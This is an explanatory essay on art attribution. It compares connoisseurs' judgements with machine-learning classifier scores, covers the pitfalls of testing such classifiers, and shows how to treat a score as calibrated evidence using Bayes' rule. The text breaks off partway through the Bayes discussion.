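# Combining connoisseurs and algorithms in art attribution

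## Attribution decisions and the scores algorithms give

Attribution is the judgement of who made a work of art. Old paintings often have no signature, or have one that somebody else added, and many were made in workshops where several people painted, so someone usually has to argue for who made them. For some three hundred years this has been the work of connoisseurs, experts who judge authorship mainly by looking closely at a work and comparing it with accepted ones. Around 2000, computer scientists began to write programs for the same job, and companies now sell the service. An owner sends in a photograph and receives a score, usually a percentage for or against a named artist. The scores often conflict with connoisseurs' judgements. Whoever has to catalogue, buy or hang the picture must then make one decision from two very different kinds of assessment.

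*Authentications and Attributions* (2009), from the College Art Association (CAA), a professional body for art historians in the United States, separates two tasks that people conflate in everyday speech. Authentication is a yes-or-no decision about whether a work is by a particular artist. Attribution identifies the artist, and in practice it is a reasoned, graded judgement that stays open to revision. Computer scientists mostly work on the yes-or-no question, as the art historian Kiersten Thamm points out in Navigating.art's *What a confidence score can't tell you*, while art historians mostly work on the graded one.

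### The decision and who takes it

Auction catalogues define the grades of attribution most fully. Sotheby's *Glossary of Terms* defines seven for a painting connected with a named artist, and presents each as opinion rather than fact.

| Catalogue wording | What Sotheby's means by it |
|---|---|
| The artist's name alone | A work by the artist |
| Attributed to | Probably by the artist's hand, but with less certainty |
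| Studio of | By an unknown hand in the artist's studio, perhaps under the artist's direction |
| Circle of | By an unidentified but distinct hand close to the artist, not necessarily a pupil |
| Follower of | By someone working in the artist's style, at or near the same time |
| Style of, manner of | In the artist's style but later |
| After | A copy of a known work by the artist |

Only the top line amounts to calling a work autograph, meaning made by the artist's own hand. The list also mixes two scales. "Attributed to" expresses doubt about the maker, whereas "studio of" can be a confident statement that somebody else did the painting. A score has a single scale, and a middling score could go with either term. Usage also varies. Artnet News puts "circle of" further from the artist than "follower of", while Sotheby's definitions suggest the reverse.

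CAA reserves the word "forgery" for purposeful misrepresentation, most often with a fraudulent signature. An honest studio copy that later owners mistook for the master's own work is misattributed rather than forged.

Various people and institutions make attribution decisions. A scholar compiling a catalogue raisonné, the reference list of an artist's accepted works, decides which pictures to include. Museum curators choose the wording on the label. Auction houses must decide before the sale date and guarantee what they print, a combination that often leads to errors, according to *A deep learning perspective on Rubens' attribution* (Afifi, Kalimullin and colleagues, 2025). Some artists' foundations have run committees to rule on submitted works. The Pollock-Krasner Foundation closed its committee in 1996, and the attribution of many purported Pollocks remains unresolved, according to *The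 Art of Connoisseurship* (Busby, 2026). Courts rule in fraud cases and when an owner sues.

The threat of a lawsuit also makes some experts unwilling to give opinions. CAA advises independent art historians to give no opinion without insurance, indemnification and a signed release from the owner, and Afifi and colleagues describe specialists who now avoid public judgement. A company with a classifier can fill the resulting gap in the market.

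Most of this caution comes from the money at stake. Rubens charged twice as much for his own paintings as for his workshop's. In CODART's *On AI and Connoisseurship* (2023), Nils Büttner, chair of the Centrum Rubenianum in Antwerp, says a painting by Rubens himself is now worth one thousand to ten thousand times as much as a workshop copy. The grade given to a picture also determines whether later scholars treat it as evidence of how the artist painted, and accepting a doubtful picture will distort later comparisons.

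### Close looking, documents and the laboratory

CAA considers art-historical documentation, stylistic connoisseurship, and technical or scientific analysis all necessary to good practice. It recommends a consensus of all three, if possible from a group of scholars and conservators. The companies accept this scheme, at least in writing. In *Framework for Responsible Use of AI in Art Authentication* (Popovici, Tarsis and colleagues, 2025), the Swiss firm Art Recognition and the non-profit Center for Art Law call the same three the pillars of authentication and offer AI as a further layer of analysis.

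Documentation is chiefly provenance, the record of who owned an object and where it has been, along with exhibition lists, account books and letters that mention it. A good chain of ownership can strongly support an attribution, but many pictures have gaps in theirs, and skilled forgers supply false papers with their paintings.

Technical examination, such as tree-ring dating of panels, pigment analysis, X-rays and infrared imaging, is much better at ruling a maker out than at confirming one. The case against the German forger Wolfgang Beltracchi, sentenced in 2011, depended on at least one pigment that did not exist in the lifetimes of the modernists he imitated. Rubens and his assistants used the same ready-primed panels, bought by the dozen, and paint from the same pot, so in Büttner's view laboratory tests do little to show which of them applied the paint.

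Connoisseurs address that question by looking closely, and their best-known method is that of Giovanni Morelli, an Italian trained in medicine who published his first articles on the subject between 1874 and 1876 under a Russian pseudonym. *Morelli, Freud and Sherlock Holmes* (Ginzburg and Davin, 1980) explains that Morelli considered a painter's most famous traits, such as the upturned eyes of Perugino's figures or the smile of Leonardo's women, the worst guide because they are the easiest to imitate. He looked instead at ear lobes, fingernails and the shapes of fingers and toes, which painters repeat "by force of habit, almost unconsciously" and which copyists neglect. He learned how a master painted ears in securely attributed works, then looked for the same form in the doubtful one.

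Morelli used this method to reattribute 46 works in one Dresden gallery, according to History Today's *The Birth of Giovanni Morelli*. The most celebrated was a reclining Venus, which the gallery considered Sassoferrato's copy of a lost Titian and Morelli attributed to Giorgione. D'Angelo (2017), in *Giovanni Morelli e l'estetica positivistica*, recalls that he also demoted the gallery's much-admired Correggio, a Magdalene, to an eighteenth-century copy. Critics called the procedure mechanical, and D'Angelo asks whether such details can be enough for an attribution. Connoisseurs today also weigh quality, composition, condition and workshop habits, but they still depend on comparison. Büttner concedes that a comparison is only as good as the reference works, and that choosing them is inevitably subjective.

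### From photograph to score

A classifier also works by comparison, and here too someone must first choose the pictures. The Rubens study by Afifi and colleagues, done for the company Art Discovery, is a good example because it reports nearly every step.

An art historian assembled photographs of 85 paintings whose attribution to Rubens nobody on the team disputed and, as a comparison set, 56 by other painters, mostly contemporaries close to him in style such as van Dyck and Jordaens. The team then cut each photograph into tiles of 512 by 512 pixels. At their standard resolution of about 5 pixels per millimetre, each tile covers an area of the painting roughly ten centimetres across. Tiling provides the fixed-size inputs that networks need and produces 12,385 training and test examples, though these come from only 141 paintings.

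In training, the network converts each tile into a number *p* between 0 and 1. The program then assigns a penalty of −ln(*p*) if the tile's label is Rubens and −ln(1 − *p*) if it is not. For an output of 0.9, the penalty is about 0.1 on a Rubens tile and 2.3 on a van Dyck tile. After each batch of tiles, the program adjusts the network's weights slightly to lower the penalty, and it went through the training paintings 200 times. The team trained five such networks on 113 paintings, kept 14 for tuning and held back the last 14 for testing.

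For a new picture, each of the five networks returns a number for every tile. The program combines these into one score per tile, then averages the tile scores. Afifi and colleagues used the tuning paintings to set the dividing line at 0.608. Rubens's oil sketch *Aurora Abducting Cephalus* scored 0.6719, with 13 of its 20 tiles above the line, so the program classed it as a Rubens. Van Dyck's *Charles I* scored 0.2883, with none of its 90 tiles above the line. A score of 0.6719 does not mean there is a 67 per cent chance that Rubens painted the sketch.

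Teams combine patch scores in different ways, and the method can change the verdict. *Art Authentication with Vision Transformers* (Schaerf, Popovici and Postma, 2023) also averages them, while *Patch-Based Spatial Authorship Attribution in Human–Robot Collaborative Paintings* (Chen and Alves-Oliveira, 2026) takes a majority vote. If 60 per cent of a picture's patches score 0.65, the rest score 0.10 and the threshold is 0.5, a majority vote accepts the picture, but the average is 0.43, so averaging rejects it. Patch size also matters. In *Analysis of Dutch Master Paintings with Convolutional Neural Networks*, Frank and Frank (2020) got their best results on Rembrandt portraits with tiles about as large as the sitter's face. Tiles small enough to show only brushwork did little better than guessing for Rembrandt, but for Van Gogh they worked better than large ones.

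Many reports add a heat map, a coloured overlay on the painting that can show one of two different things. Frank and Frank's "probability map" colours each area by its score. In Rembrandt's portrait of the preacher Johannes Wtenbogaert, it marks one hand as strongly unlike Rembrandt, which fits the view of the Rembrandt scholar Ernst van de Wetering that an assistant painted the hands. Frank and Frank caution that a low score may also come from restoration, from Rembrandt working in an unusual manner, from retouching of the photograph, or from neighbouring tiles that overlap the area. An attention map of the kind that the Grad-CAM technique produces shows which areas most affected the result, whether they raised or lowered the score. Popovici and colleagues describe a heat map in one place as showing how much of the artist's hand is likely present in each section, and in another as showing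 the regions that most influenced the output. A red patch could therefore mean that the master probably painted the area or only that the area influenced the result, so an expert needs to know which kind of map it is.

Classifiers of this type work only from photographs, whereas CAA tells art historians to study the original before giving an opinion and to state when they have not. Photographs flatten the relief of the paint, and colours vary widely between reproductions. Images of very large paintings can also lack detail. Büttner notes that the best available image of Rubens's *Great Last Judgment*, which is more than six metres high, has about 30 pixels per square centimetre, while Afifi and colleagues' standard implies about 2,500. Afifi and colleagues' networks also receive only tiles, never a whole composition. Schaerf and colleagues partly address this by adding a reduced image of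 the picture's central square. Neither method uses the back of the panel, the pigments, the ownership record or the restorer's notes.

### Labels that rest on earlier opinion

Checking whether a classifier or a connoisseur attributed a painting correctly requires knowing who painted it, and for old pictures this is rarely known. The labels in the training and test sets come from catalogues and scholarly agreement, which rest on the judgment of earlier connoisseurs, supported by documents where these survive. Schaerf and colleagues took their Van Goghs from the standard catalogue raisonné and excluded the ones that experts now doubt. This is sensible, but the labels still depend on expert opinion.

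Expert attributions change over time. Frank and Frank recount that scholars credited Rembrandt with 711 works a century ago, that only 250 had survived the Rembrandt Research Project's scrutiny by 1989, and that the project restored about 90 before it disbanded in 2011. A classifier trained on the 1989 list would have learned from different examples than one trained on the 2011 list, and each would have looked accurate when judged against its own list.

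The "not by the artist" labels are even less reliable. One of Schaerf and colleagues' comparison sets includes two pictures that auctioneers had catalogued as "Attributed to Vincent van Gogh". By Sotheby's definition, that wording means he probably painted them, yet they were labelled as not his in training. Afifi and colleagues likewise included a few works that may be by Rubens among their non-Rubens examples. Comparison sets are also usually incomplete. *Handcrafted Feature-Assisted One-Class Learning for Artist Authentication in Historical Drawings* (2026) points out that one can rarely list everyone else who might have made a work.

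The label and the score conflict for Rubens's *Head of a Young Man*, which scored 0.4310, with no tile above the threshold. Afifi and colleagues kept it as a Rubens because it is well documented and widely accepted, and because their training set held few studies of heads. They may well be right. But the art historian Julius Held had questioned the picture too, and the score alone cannot show whether the network or the experts were mistaken.

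A few researchers have avoided the problem by having paintings made to order, so that they know who painted each one and can tell for certain when an algorithm is wrong. Chen and Alves-Oliveira used seven canvases by one artist and eight by a robotic arm. Liu (2022), in *When The Art Connoisseur Is a Robot*, reports that researchers at Case Western University had four art students paint three water lilies each with the same materials, and scanned the height of the paint surface instead of relying on photographs. But these paintings differ from those of a seventeenth-century workshop because they have not accumulated centuries of varnish and nobody was trying to deceive. Authorship can also be uncertain in made-to-order paintings. Chen and Alves-Oliveira had the artist and the robot paint five more canvases together, and declined to compute an accuracy for them because nobody could reliably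 assign every patch to one or the other.

### Following a wrong score, rejecting a right one

Popovici and colleagues warn that users may accept an algorithm's results uncritically or reject them out of mistrust. Over-reliance means following the output when it is wrong, and under-reliance means rejecting or discounting it when it is right.

In a hypothetical case, the curator Ines Maar thinks a panel, *Old Woman with a Candle*, is "studio of" a certain Antwerp master because the hands are weak. A classifier then returns a score of 0.84 for the master, well above its threshold. If an assistant painted the panel and Maar changes the label to the master's name, she over-relies on the classifier by giving up a correct answer. If the master painted it and she keeps "studio of" and sets the score aside, she under-relies on it. The panel, the score and her initial reasons are the same in both versions,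 and the only difference is who painted the panel, which in real cases is the question in dispute.

A single panel can rarely show that a curator gave an algorithm's score too much weight. To find out how she treats scores, researchers would have to give her a series of works whose makers are known and record her opinion of each before she sees the score. Without that first opinion, they can't tell a curator who followed a wrong score from one who had already made the same mistake.

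The same person can also make both errors. Suppose the master did paint the panel, and Maar, who has studied him for twenty years, dismissed the score. The same week, a dealer shows her a landscape sketch from a school she hardly knows. She is inclined to accept the name on the frame, but the classifier returns 0.21 and she rejects the name, which was correct. She relied too little on the algorithm for the picture she knew best and too much for the one she knew least. Advice to trust it more would help with the panel but do harm with the sketch.

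## Checking how reliable the connoisseur and the algorithm are

How far Ines Maar should move from her first opinion depends on how often she and the classifier are each right about Antwerp workshop pictures. Reliability here means both repeatability, which is getting the same answer for the same picture on another day or from another competent judge, and accuracy, which is getting the true answer. Art historians have learned something about how repeatable connoisseurs' judgments are, but repeatability alone does not give an error rate. Developers of classifiers usually report accuracy, but they mostly measure agreement with a catalogue.

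### Connoisseurs revising their own list

The Rembrandt Research Project, a group of Dutch art historians, set out in 1968 to settle which paintings were Rembrandt's. By Frank and Frank's figures, the number of accepted works fell from 711 to 250 by 1989, and then about 90 were readmitted. These counts can't show which list is right. If the final list of roughly 340 is right, the 1989 list left out about a quarter of Rembrandt's paintings, but if the 1989 list was right, the project later readmitted some 90 pictures by other people.

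Part of the swing came from how the members combined their views. They often disagreed about style, and Frank and Frank write that this disagreement often led to rejection. Such a rule produces false rejections even when every member is good. Suppose five connoisseurs each recognise a genuine Rembrandt nine times in ten and make their mistakes independently. All five will accept only 59 per cent of the genuine pictures (0.9⁵). Real colleagues share training and influence one another, so they would reject fewer genuine pictures than this, but still more than one member would alone. The rejected works included a signed self-portrait of 1637 and the Frick Collection's *Polish Rider*, which scholars now accept again. Van de Wetering, who belonged to the project, later described its first verdict as doubt rather than rejection. A graded catalogue can record that distinction, but it is lost when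 somebody reduces the catalogue to a list of Rembrandts and non-Rembrandts.

Museums are still revising their attributions. A spokesman for the Mauritshuis in The Hague told DutchNews.nl (2019) that of the 18 paintings the museum had bought as Rembrandts, 11 were genuine, five had lost the attribution and two were in doubt. In April 2025 the museum announced that Rembrandt had not painted its *Study of an Old Man* or its *Portrait of Rembrandt with a Lace Collar*, and that it was undecided about a third picture, *Tronie of an Old Man*, according to The Irish Times' *Two prized ‘Rembrandts’ were painted by someone else, reveals Dutch museum* (2025). The museum is certain that the signature on the *Study* is Rembrandt's, added while the paint was still wet. It nevertheless thinks someone he employed painted the picture, according to DutchNews.nl's *Two “Rembrandts” at the Mauritshuis are not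 by the master* (2025). Even a genuine signature can therefore be poor evidence of who painted a picture.

Laboratory tests occasionally provide an independent check on attributions. Afifi and colleagues cite a 2020 study at the Museum Ludwig in Cologne, which found that almost half of the examined works attributed to Russian and Soviet modernists were fakes. This share cannot be treated as connoisseurs' general error rate, because forgeries are very common in that field and a museum may well examine its most suspicious pictures first.

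### Repeating an attribution study

Rulkens, Peels and colleagues (2025) tested repeatability more deliberately in *The attribution of two portraits of Rembrandt revisited*. They revisited a 1998–99 study of two similar portraits of Rembrandt, one in the Mauritshuis in The Hague and one in the Germanisches Nationalmuseum in Nuremberg. The original researchers had attributed the Nuremberg portrait to Rembrandt and considered the one in The Hague a copy, according to *A replication study in dendrochronology* (2025), the tree-ring part of the new project. Rulkens and colleagues again asked whether Rembrandt painted each portrait and how the two are related.

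They checked the old study in two ways. First they repeated it as closely as they could. Then they ran an improved version with newer technical methods and brought the two paintings together so that experts could compare them in person. They devised a written procedure for that meeting, the Attribution Expert Consensus Meeting, intended to limit the effects of group dynamics and to let others repeat the exercise. Both versions supported the original conclusions. The procedure also showed that the experts differed in how they argued and in how much they valued each piece of evidence.

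This agreement is encouraging, but it concerns a single pair of pictures. The first verdict had also been in print for two decades, so specialists could have known it before they looked. No document independent of the experts records who painted either panel, so the agreement shows that the conclusion is repeatable but doesn't establish that it is true. Rulkens has since extended the work to paintings associated with Rubens in a dissertation, according to VU Amsterdam's *Original works by Rembrandt and Rubens* (2026).

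Measuring a particular connoisseur's error rate requires a blind test. The organiser needs pictures whose makers are known from contracts or payments, or because the pictures were made to order, and many should be by pupils and copyists. The connoisseur records a grade and her confidence for each picture, and the organiser shows her some of them again weeks later to see whether her answers change. A specialist will recognise famous works, so the organiser has to use obscure ones or details, but details leave out the composition, the back of the panel and much else that she normally uses. The result will also be imprecise. If she gets 17 of 20 right, the 95 per cent confidence interval for her true accuracy runs from 62 to 97 per cent. The organiser should count false acceptances and false rejections separately, since the Rembrandt project's history suggests that a cautious expert can make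 few false acceptances but many false rejections.

### What lies behind 98 per cent

The best-known figures for classifiers are much higher. For *Using machine learning to distinguish between authentic and imitation Jackson Pollock poured paintings*, Smith, Holt and colleagues (2024) assembled images of 189 works by Pollock, 284 poured works by others, including known imitations from forgery disputes, and 115 abstract pictures made without pouring, by painters such as Klee and Kandinsky. They cut each picture into square tiles of many sizes, from 10 centimetres upwards, because Pollock's patterns look alike at different scales. They then averaged the tile scores and accepted a picture as a Pollock if its average reached 0.56. Accuracy was 98.9 per cent. The two errors were both false acceptances, one of a canvas painted by a mechanical pendulum and the other of a work by Henri Michaux, which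 scored 0.95.

Smith and colleagues kept all the tiles from each painting together when they split the data between training and testing, but two other choices biased their result upward. They tried several random selections of validation pictures, which are used to compare versions of the model, and kept the selection that gave the best results. They also set the threshold to maximise accuracy on the same images they used to calculate the 98.9 per cent figure. Only 37 works, 14 of them Pollocks, were not used to choose the model. Even a perfect result on 37 works would be compatible with a true error rate of about 8 per cent.

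A small follow-up test is more useful to a buyer than the main figure. The team ran nine further works by Michaux through the classifier, which accepted two as Pollocks. Poured paintings by amateurs imitating Pollock at organised events scored below 0.01 on average. The classifier is evidently good at rejecting beginners but less reliable with an accomplished artist who worked in a similar way.

Ugail, Stork and colleagues (2023), in *Deep transfer learning for visual analysis and attribution of paintings by Raphael*, report 98 per cent accuracy using 49 images of Raphaels and 49 of other paintings. The other painters they name are Rembrandt, Peter Lely and van Dyck, all born decades after Raphael's death in 1520. A network could do well by learning to tell early sixteenth-century paintings from seventeenth-century ones, and Ugail and colleagues acknowledge that they did not explore a wide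 range of comparison works. The 98 per cent figure is also hard to reconstruct. Their procedure sets aside 20 per cent of the images for testing, which is about 20 pictures, so each mistake lowers the accuracy by five percentage points. A single test could give 95 or 100 per cent, but not 98, so the figure must come from repeated runs, altered copies of the images or a larger set.

Ugail and colleagues found that this first model sometimes failed to tell imitations from Raphaels, so they added a second check based on edges in the image. They then retrained the model on all the pictures, including the test ones, which is a common final step but left no separate pictures for testing the finished version. For the *Madonna della Rosa* in the Prado, the tool returned 0.57 for the whole picture and 0.37 for a section that includes Joseph's face. They connect the lower score with a scholarly suspicion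 that Raphael's associate Giulio Romano took part. They may be right about Romano, but the model was trained to separate Raphael from Rembrandt and van Dyck, and had little training in separating him from his own assistants.

### Pupils are harder than strangers

Schaerf and colleagues provide the clearest evidence of how much the comparison set matters, because they changed it within one study. Most works in their first set were by painters such as Cézanne and Toulouse-Lautrec, and about a tenth were imitations of Van Gogh. Their second set contained only imitations. They trained two kinds of network on each set and averaged the results of 20 random splits.

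| Network | Comparison set | Van Goghs right | Other painters' own work right | Imitations right |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| EfficientNetB5 | Mostly other painters | 95.4% | 97.5% | 52.7% |
| Swin-Tiny | Mostly other painters | 91.2% | 95.4% | 52.6% |
| EfficientNetB5 | Imitations only | 95.6% | None in the set | 73.2% |
| Swin-Tiny | Imitations only | 87.5% | None in the set | 84.2% |

After training mostly on other painters, both networks did barely better than chance on imitations. The overall accuracy hid this because imitations were scarce. With accuracies of 97.5 per cent on contemporaries and 52.7 per cent on imitations, the same network would score 93 per cent on a set with nine contemporaries for every imitation, and 75 per cent on an even mixture. Training on imitations helped considerably, although Swin-Tiny then rejected more real Van Goghs. Some of the gain may have arisen because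 half the imitations in the second set were new ones from auction archives, which may have been easier to recognise.

Accuracy falls in this way because a network can use any regular difference between two groups of pictures. Raphael and Rembrandt differ in costume, lighting, subject and paint handling. A pupil, however, used his master's materials, copied his compositions and trained for years to paint as he did. Most of the easy differences therefore disappear, and those that remain are small compared with how much each painter varies from picture to picture. Suppose one measurement, such as the typical length of a brushstroke, follows a bell curve of the same width for each of two painters. If the averages are four standard deviations apart, the best dividing line sorts 98 per cent of pictures correctly. At two standard deviations it sorts 84 per cent correctly, and at one only 69 per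 cent. If another painter worked on part of a pupil's canvas, the gap narrows further, because the picture's single label is wrong for some of its tiles.

In *Attribution and Evaluation of Works of Art*, Colizzi, Soares da Costa Filho and Lorusso took on the harder problem. They tested how well four models could identify the painter, using 1,578 images of portraits by Rembrandt and 15 painters of his circle. The best model, ResNet50, was right on 72 per cent of the test images, and the worst on 12 per cent. ResNet50 assigned more than a fifth of Govaert Flinck's pictures to Ferdinand Bol, and some by Carel Fabritius to Rembrandt. Flinck, Bol and Fabritius all studied with Rembrandt. The 72 per cent is not directly comparable with the 98 per cent for Raphael, because a random guess is right about 6 per cent of the time among 16 painters and half the time between two. ResNet50 did well compared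 with guessing, but it would still be wrong too often to settle a cataloguer's choice between Bol and Flinck.

Even the 72 per cent figure needs checking. Colizzi and colleagues say each painter has between 84 and 100 works in the set, yet only about a dozen paintings by Fabritius are known to survive, so the images under his name must include repeats, details or doubtful attributions. The paper also reports high precision for Jan Lievens and Nicolaes Maes, who are not in its list of 16 painters. For *The Auctioneer*, a disputed portrait in New York, the model gave Fabritius and Aert de Gelder 9 per cent each and every other painter 6 per cent, so it barely distinguished between the painters. Yet the same table gives a "predicted attribution" of 71 per cent, which doesn't follow from those numbers.

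For Rubens, Afifi and colleagues report about 85 per cent accuracy on 14 test paintings, or 12 correct. The 95 per cent interval around that result runs from 57 to 98 per cent, and a program that called every picture a Rubens would have scored 64 per cent, since nine of the 14 were his. The other five are far too few to estimate how often the tool would accept a van Dyck as a Rubens. The tool correctly rejected a studio copy of Rubens's portrait of the Duke of Buckingham, with a score of 0.3410, and narrowly accepted *Samson and Delilah*, with a score of 0.6547 against a threshold of 0.608. The team at Art Recognition, a rival company that also sells algorithmic analysis, is among those who doubt or reject the attribution of *Samson and Delilah* to Rubens.

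By contrast, Frank and Frank's classifier made no mistakes on 24 test portraits by Rembrandt and others, including his students. The comparison portraits in their dataset ranged from workshop pictures to works by Frans Hals, which they describe as easy to distinguish even for a non-specialist, so the perfect score is less impressive if few of the 24 were hard. The test was also small enough that the true error rate could be as high as 12 per cent.

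A buyer may also wonder whether a general-purpose AI system could judge authenticity without special training. *CARTBENCH* (2026) tested vision-language models, which answer questions about pictures in words, on Chinese art from the Palace Museum in Beijing. The best model correctly answered 84 per cent of 14,421 questions about subjects, techniques and periods. To test authentication, art specialists chose ten pairs, each containing a genuine work and a close imitation, and asked the models to pick the genuine one. The best models got six right and the others four or five, while guessing would give five on average. Experts who examined the errors found that the models relied too much on seals, inscriptions and rich surface detail, and too little on whether the brushwork was coherent as a whole. Ten pairs are too few to rank the models, since guessing would give eight or more correct answers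 about once in 18 tries. Much stronger models have also appeared since. Even for those, answering questions about art well is probably no guarantee of being able to spot an imitation.

### Faults in the test

The most damaging mistake, and an easy one to make, is to cut paintings into tiles and then divide the tiles at random between training and test data. Tiles from the same painting then end up in both sets. They share a canvas weave, varnish, light source and camera, so the network can recognise the painting instead of the painter, and its accuracy will fall sharply on a new picture. Schaerf and colleagues, Afifi and colleagues and the Pollock team all split the data by whole painting first. The order is less certain for the Raphael tool. Ugail and colleagues say they applied rotations, shifts and mirror images to the training pictures, but their step-by-step algorithm lists that stage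 before the split. If they worked in that order, a Raphael could be in the training data and its mirror image in the test data.

Dividing paintings into tiles also makes small tests look large. Afifi and colleagues' test used 1,236 tiles from 14 paintings. The algorithm gets tiles from the same canvas right or wrong together, so the effective sample size is 14. An accuracy of 85 per cent is therefore less precise than it would be with 1,236 independent cases, where the margin of error would be about two percentage points.

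A network might learn to recognise differences between photographs rather than between paintings. In the Pollock study, many of the Pollocks appear both in colour and in greyscale scans from the catalogue raisonné, while 100 commercial poured works came from the internet at much lower resolution than the book scans. A network might therefore associate grey or sharp images with Pollock. Smith and colleagues tested for this more thoroughly than most. They found that the two sets of Pollock photographs differed by only 0.01 in average score, that turning colour images grey lowered the average by 0.02, and that scores did not track resolution. A useful further check would be to turn the other artists' pictures grey and see whether any of their scores rise. Low resolution can also cause genuine works to be rejected. When the team cut the resolution about thirtyfold, real Pollocks scored below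 the threshold. Afifi and colleagues tried to prevent such problems by bringing every image to one physical scale and filtering out glare, noise and distortion.

A related problem is that the master's pictures and the imitations usually hang in different places. Museums photograph accepted works well, while auction houses photograph "manner of" pictures quickly and cheaply. A fair test includes accepted and rejected works from the same museum, photographed with the same camera.

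### Labels that pass on the experts' mistakes

The labels used to test a classifier come from catalogues, so a classifier can score higher by repeating the catalogue's errors. If ten out of 100 pictures have the wrong label, a program that names the true painter every time scores 90 per cent, while one that reproduces the catalogue exactly scores 100. A buyer who compares only these scores will choose the less accurate program.

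A network absorbs more of the error in its labels when the mistakes have a pattern. Ten labels that are wrong at random mostly add noise to the training, because no visual feature connects them. But connoisseurs' mistakes tend to have a pattern. The Rembrandt project may have tended to reject pictures on which its members disagreed, and they may have disagreed most about pictures in an unusual manner. If so, the 1989 list covered a narrower range of styles than Rembrandt painted in. A network trained on that list would give low scores to unusual but genuine works, and those scores would look like independent support for having rejected them.

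Frank and Frank's study shows how close this is to real practice. The non-Rembrandt half of their training set includes works once attributed to Rembrandt and since demoted to "school of" or "workshop of". They tested the classifier on six pictures whose attributions had changed, and its results matched current opinion on five. Some of that match was to be expected, since the training labels reflect current opinion. The exception was *The Man with the Golden Helmet* in Berlin, which scholars now place in Rembrandt's circle but the classifier scored at 0.85 for Rembrandt. Frank and Frank modestly question the demotion, and they count wrong labels among the sources of error that no one can remove. So when Maar and a classifier trained on her predecessors' catalogue agree, their agreement is weaker evidence than agreement between two independent judgements.

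Most teams, including Colizzi and colleagues, respond by leaving disputed pictures out. This makes the labels more reliable, but it also makes the test easier than the work buyers need done, which is judging disputed pictures. It is better to keep a separate test set whose labels rest on something other than style, such as a contract, a payment to a named assistant, a forger's confession or a pigment not yet available at the supposed date. Such sets will be small, and the signed *Study of an Old Man* shows that documents need judgement too. Developers could also train on an old catalogue and test on pictures that scholars later reattributed because of new documents or laboratory findings. If the classifier repeats the old attributions for those pictures, it has learned the experts' mistakes.

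### Tests to demand

Before relying on either party, a museum, dealer or collector should ask for the following.

- The number of whole paintings in the test set, with false acceptances and false rejections counted separately.
- The names of the painters in the comparison set, and separate results for the artist's pupils, copyists and imitators.
- Written confirmation that every tile, photograph and altered copy of a painting stayed on one side of the split, and that the developers fixed the threshold before they opened the test set.
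- Scores for two photographs of the same painting from different cameras, and for the same image in colour and in grey.
- A list of the training labels that scholars dispute, and the score for the picture in question after the developers remove those works and retrain.
- A blind trial on pictures that the buyer supplies, whose makers are known from evidence other than style.
- The same blind trial for the connoisseur, with a few pictures repeated some weeks later.

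## Working out what a score is worth as evidence

Suppose the Antwerp classifier passes all these tests. Ines Maar now trusts the developers' error figures, but she still has to decide how far a score of 0.84 for *Old Woman with a Candle* should move her from "studio of". Neither the score nor the classifier's accuracy directly gives her the probability that the master painted the panel.

### Accuracy, score and probability

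In her Navigating.art essay, Kiersten Thamm argues that press reports confuse a program's accuracy, its score for an image and the probability of authorship. Accuracy is measured across a whole test set, while a score measures how strongly the program associates one image with the works labelled as the artist's. The probability of authorship is the chance that the artist made the work centuries ago, and the program's only evidence of that is a photograph. The 85.7 per cent score that one service returned for a disputed Caravaggio is therefore not the probability that Caravaggio painted it.

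The industry's wording encourages people to mistake a score for the probability that the artist made the work. Popovici and colleagues write that the results a client receives include the "percentage likelihood that the artist in question is behind the work". The Pollock researchers chose a more careful name for their output, "Pollock Matching Factor", which refers only to a visual match.

Thamm is right that a score should not be read as a probability, but it can still be good evidence. A doctor can use a thermometer with a misprinted scale after checking it against an accurate one. Researchers can check a classifier in a similar way by testing it on pictures of known authorship.

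### Calibration

A classifier is calibrated if about 80 per cent of the pictures it scores at about 0.8 are genuine, and the same holds for other scores. To check this, a tester runs the classifier on pictures that were not used to train it, groups them by score, and compares each group's average score with the share that are genuine. This reliability table uses invented counts for 200 pictures, half of them painted by the master.

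| Score | Pictures | Average score | Genuine | Share genuine |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| 0 to 0.2 | 70 | 0.08 | 14 | 20% |
| 0.2 to 0.4 | 20 | 0.30 | 8 | 40% |
| 0.4 to 0.6 | 20 | 0.50 | 10 | 50% |
| 0.6 to 0.8 | 20 | 0.70 | 12 | 60% |
| 0.8 to 1 | 70 | 0.92 | 56 | 80% |

The usual summary is the expected calibration error. *Uncertainty in Machine Learning* (2026) defines it as the average gap, with each group weighted by its number of pictures so that a group with very few pictures cannot dominate the result. Here the error is (70 × 0.12 + 20 × 0.10 + 20 × 0 + 20 × 0.10 + 70 × 0.12) / 200, or about 10 percentage points. For cautious users, the same text suggests the largest single gap, which is 12 points here.

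This classifier is over-confident, meaning its high scores are too high and its low scores too low. Over-confidence is common. *V-ECE* (2026) traces the current interest in calibration to a 2017 finding that deep networks are systematically over-confident, a problem that later designs have only partly corrected. Morosini, Gjika and colleagues (2026) report in *Too Sharp, Too Sure* that a highly accurate classifier can still be poorly calibrated. On small image tasks, they improved calibration without losing accuracy by changing the training.

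A trustworthy table needs more pictures than many artists left. *Enhancing Authorship Attribution with Synthetic Paintings* (2026) used between 7 and 25 images for each of seven British painters, including Gainsborough and George Romney. Holding back a fifth of 25 images to fill the table would provide only five, one for each row. Even if the top row had ten pictures, eight of them genuine, the true share of genuine pictures at that score could be from 44 to 97 per cent.

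Developers can recalibrate a classifier by fitting a correction that turns raw scores into observed shares, but this requires the same scarce pictures. Small test sets also make it hard to know whether the correction worked. *A Novel Framework for Uncertainty Quantification via Proper Scores* (2025) found that common measures can substantially overstate or understate the improvement, depending on the size of the test set. More training data does not necessarily improve calibration either. In *How many LLM-labelled rows does a decision encoder need* (2026), a model was over-confident by 4.8 points when trained on 5 per cent of the data and by 6.6 points when trained on all of it. The paper recommends checking calibration on held-back examples from the setting where the model will be used.

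The value of a high score as evidence can depend heavily on how many of the paintings being tested are genuine. Half the pictures in the invented table are genuine. If only one in ten of the pictures a dealer sees is genuine, then among 1,000 pictures, 56 of the 100 genuine ones and 126 of the 900 others will score above 0.8. With the same classifier, the share of genuine works in the top row falls from 80 to 31 per cent.

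### Bayes' rule and the likelihood ratio

Two rates stay the same in the dealer's shop, provided the pictures are of the same kinds: 56 per cent of genuine works score above 0.8, and 14 per cent of the others do. Such a score is four times as probable for a genuine work as for another picture. This figure is the likelihood ratio, the probability of the finding if the attribution is true divided by its probability if the attribution is false. Bayes' rule combines it with the odds that applied before anyone saw the score:

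odds after the score = odds before the score × likelihood ratio

Odds are the probability that something is true divided by the probability that it is not. A probability of 2 per cent means odds of 2 to 98. Statisticians call the starting probability the prior.

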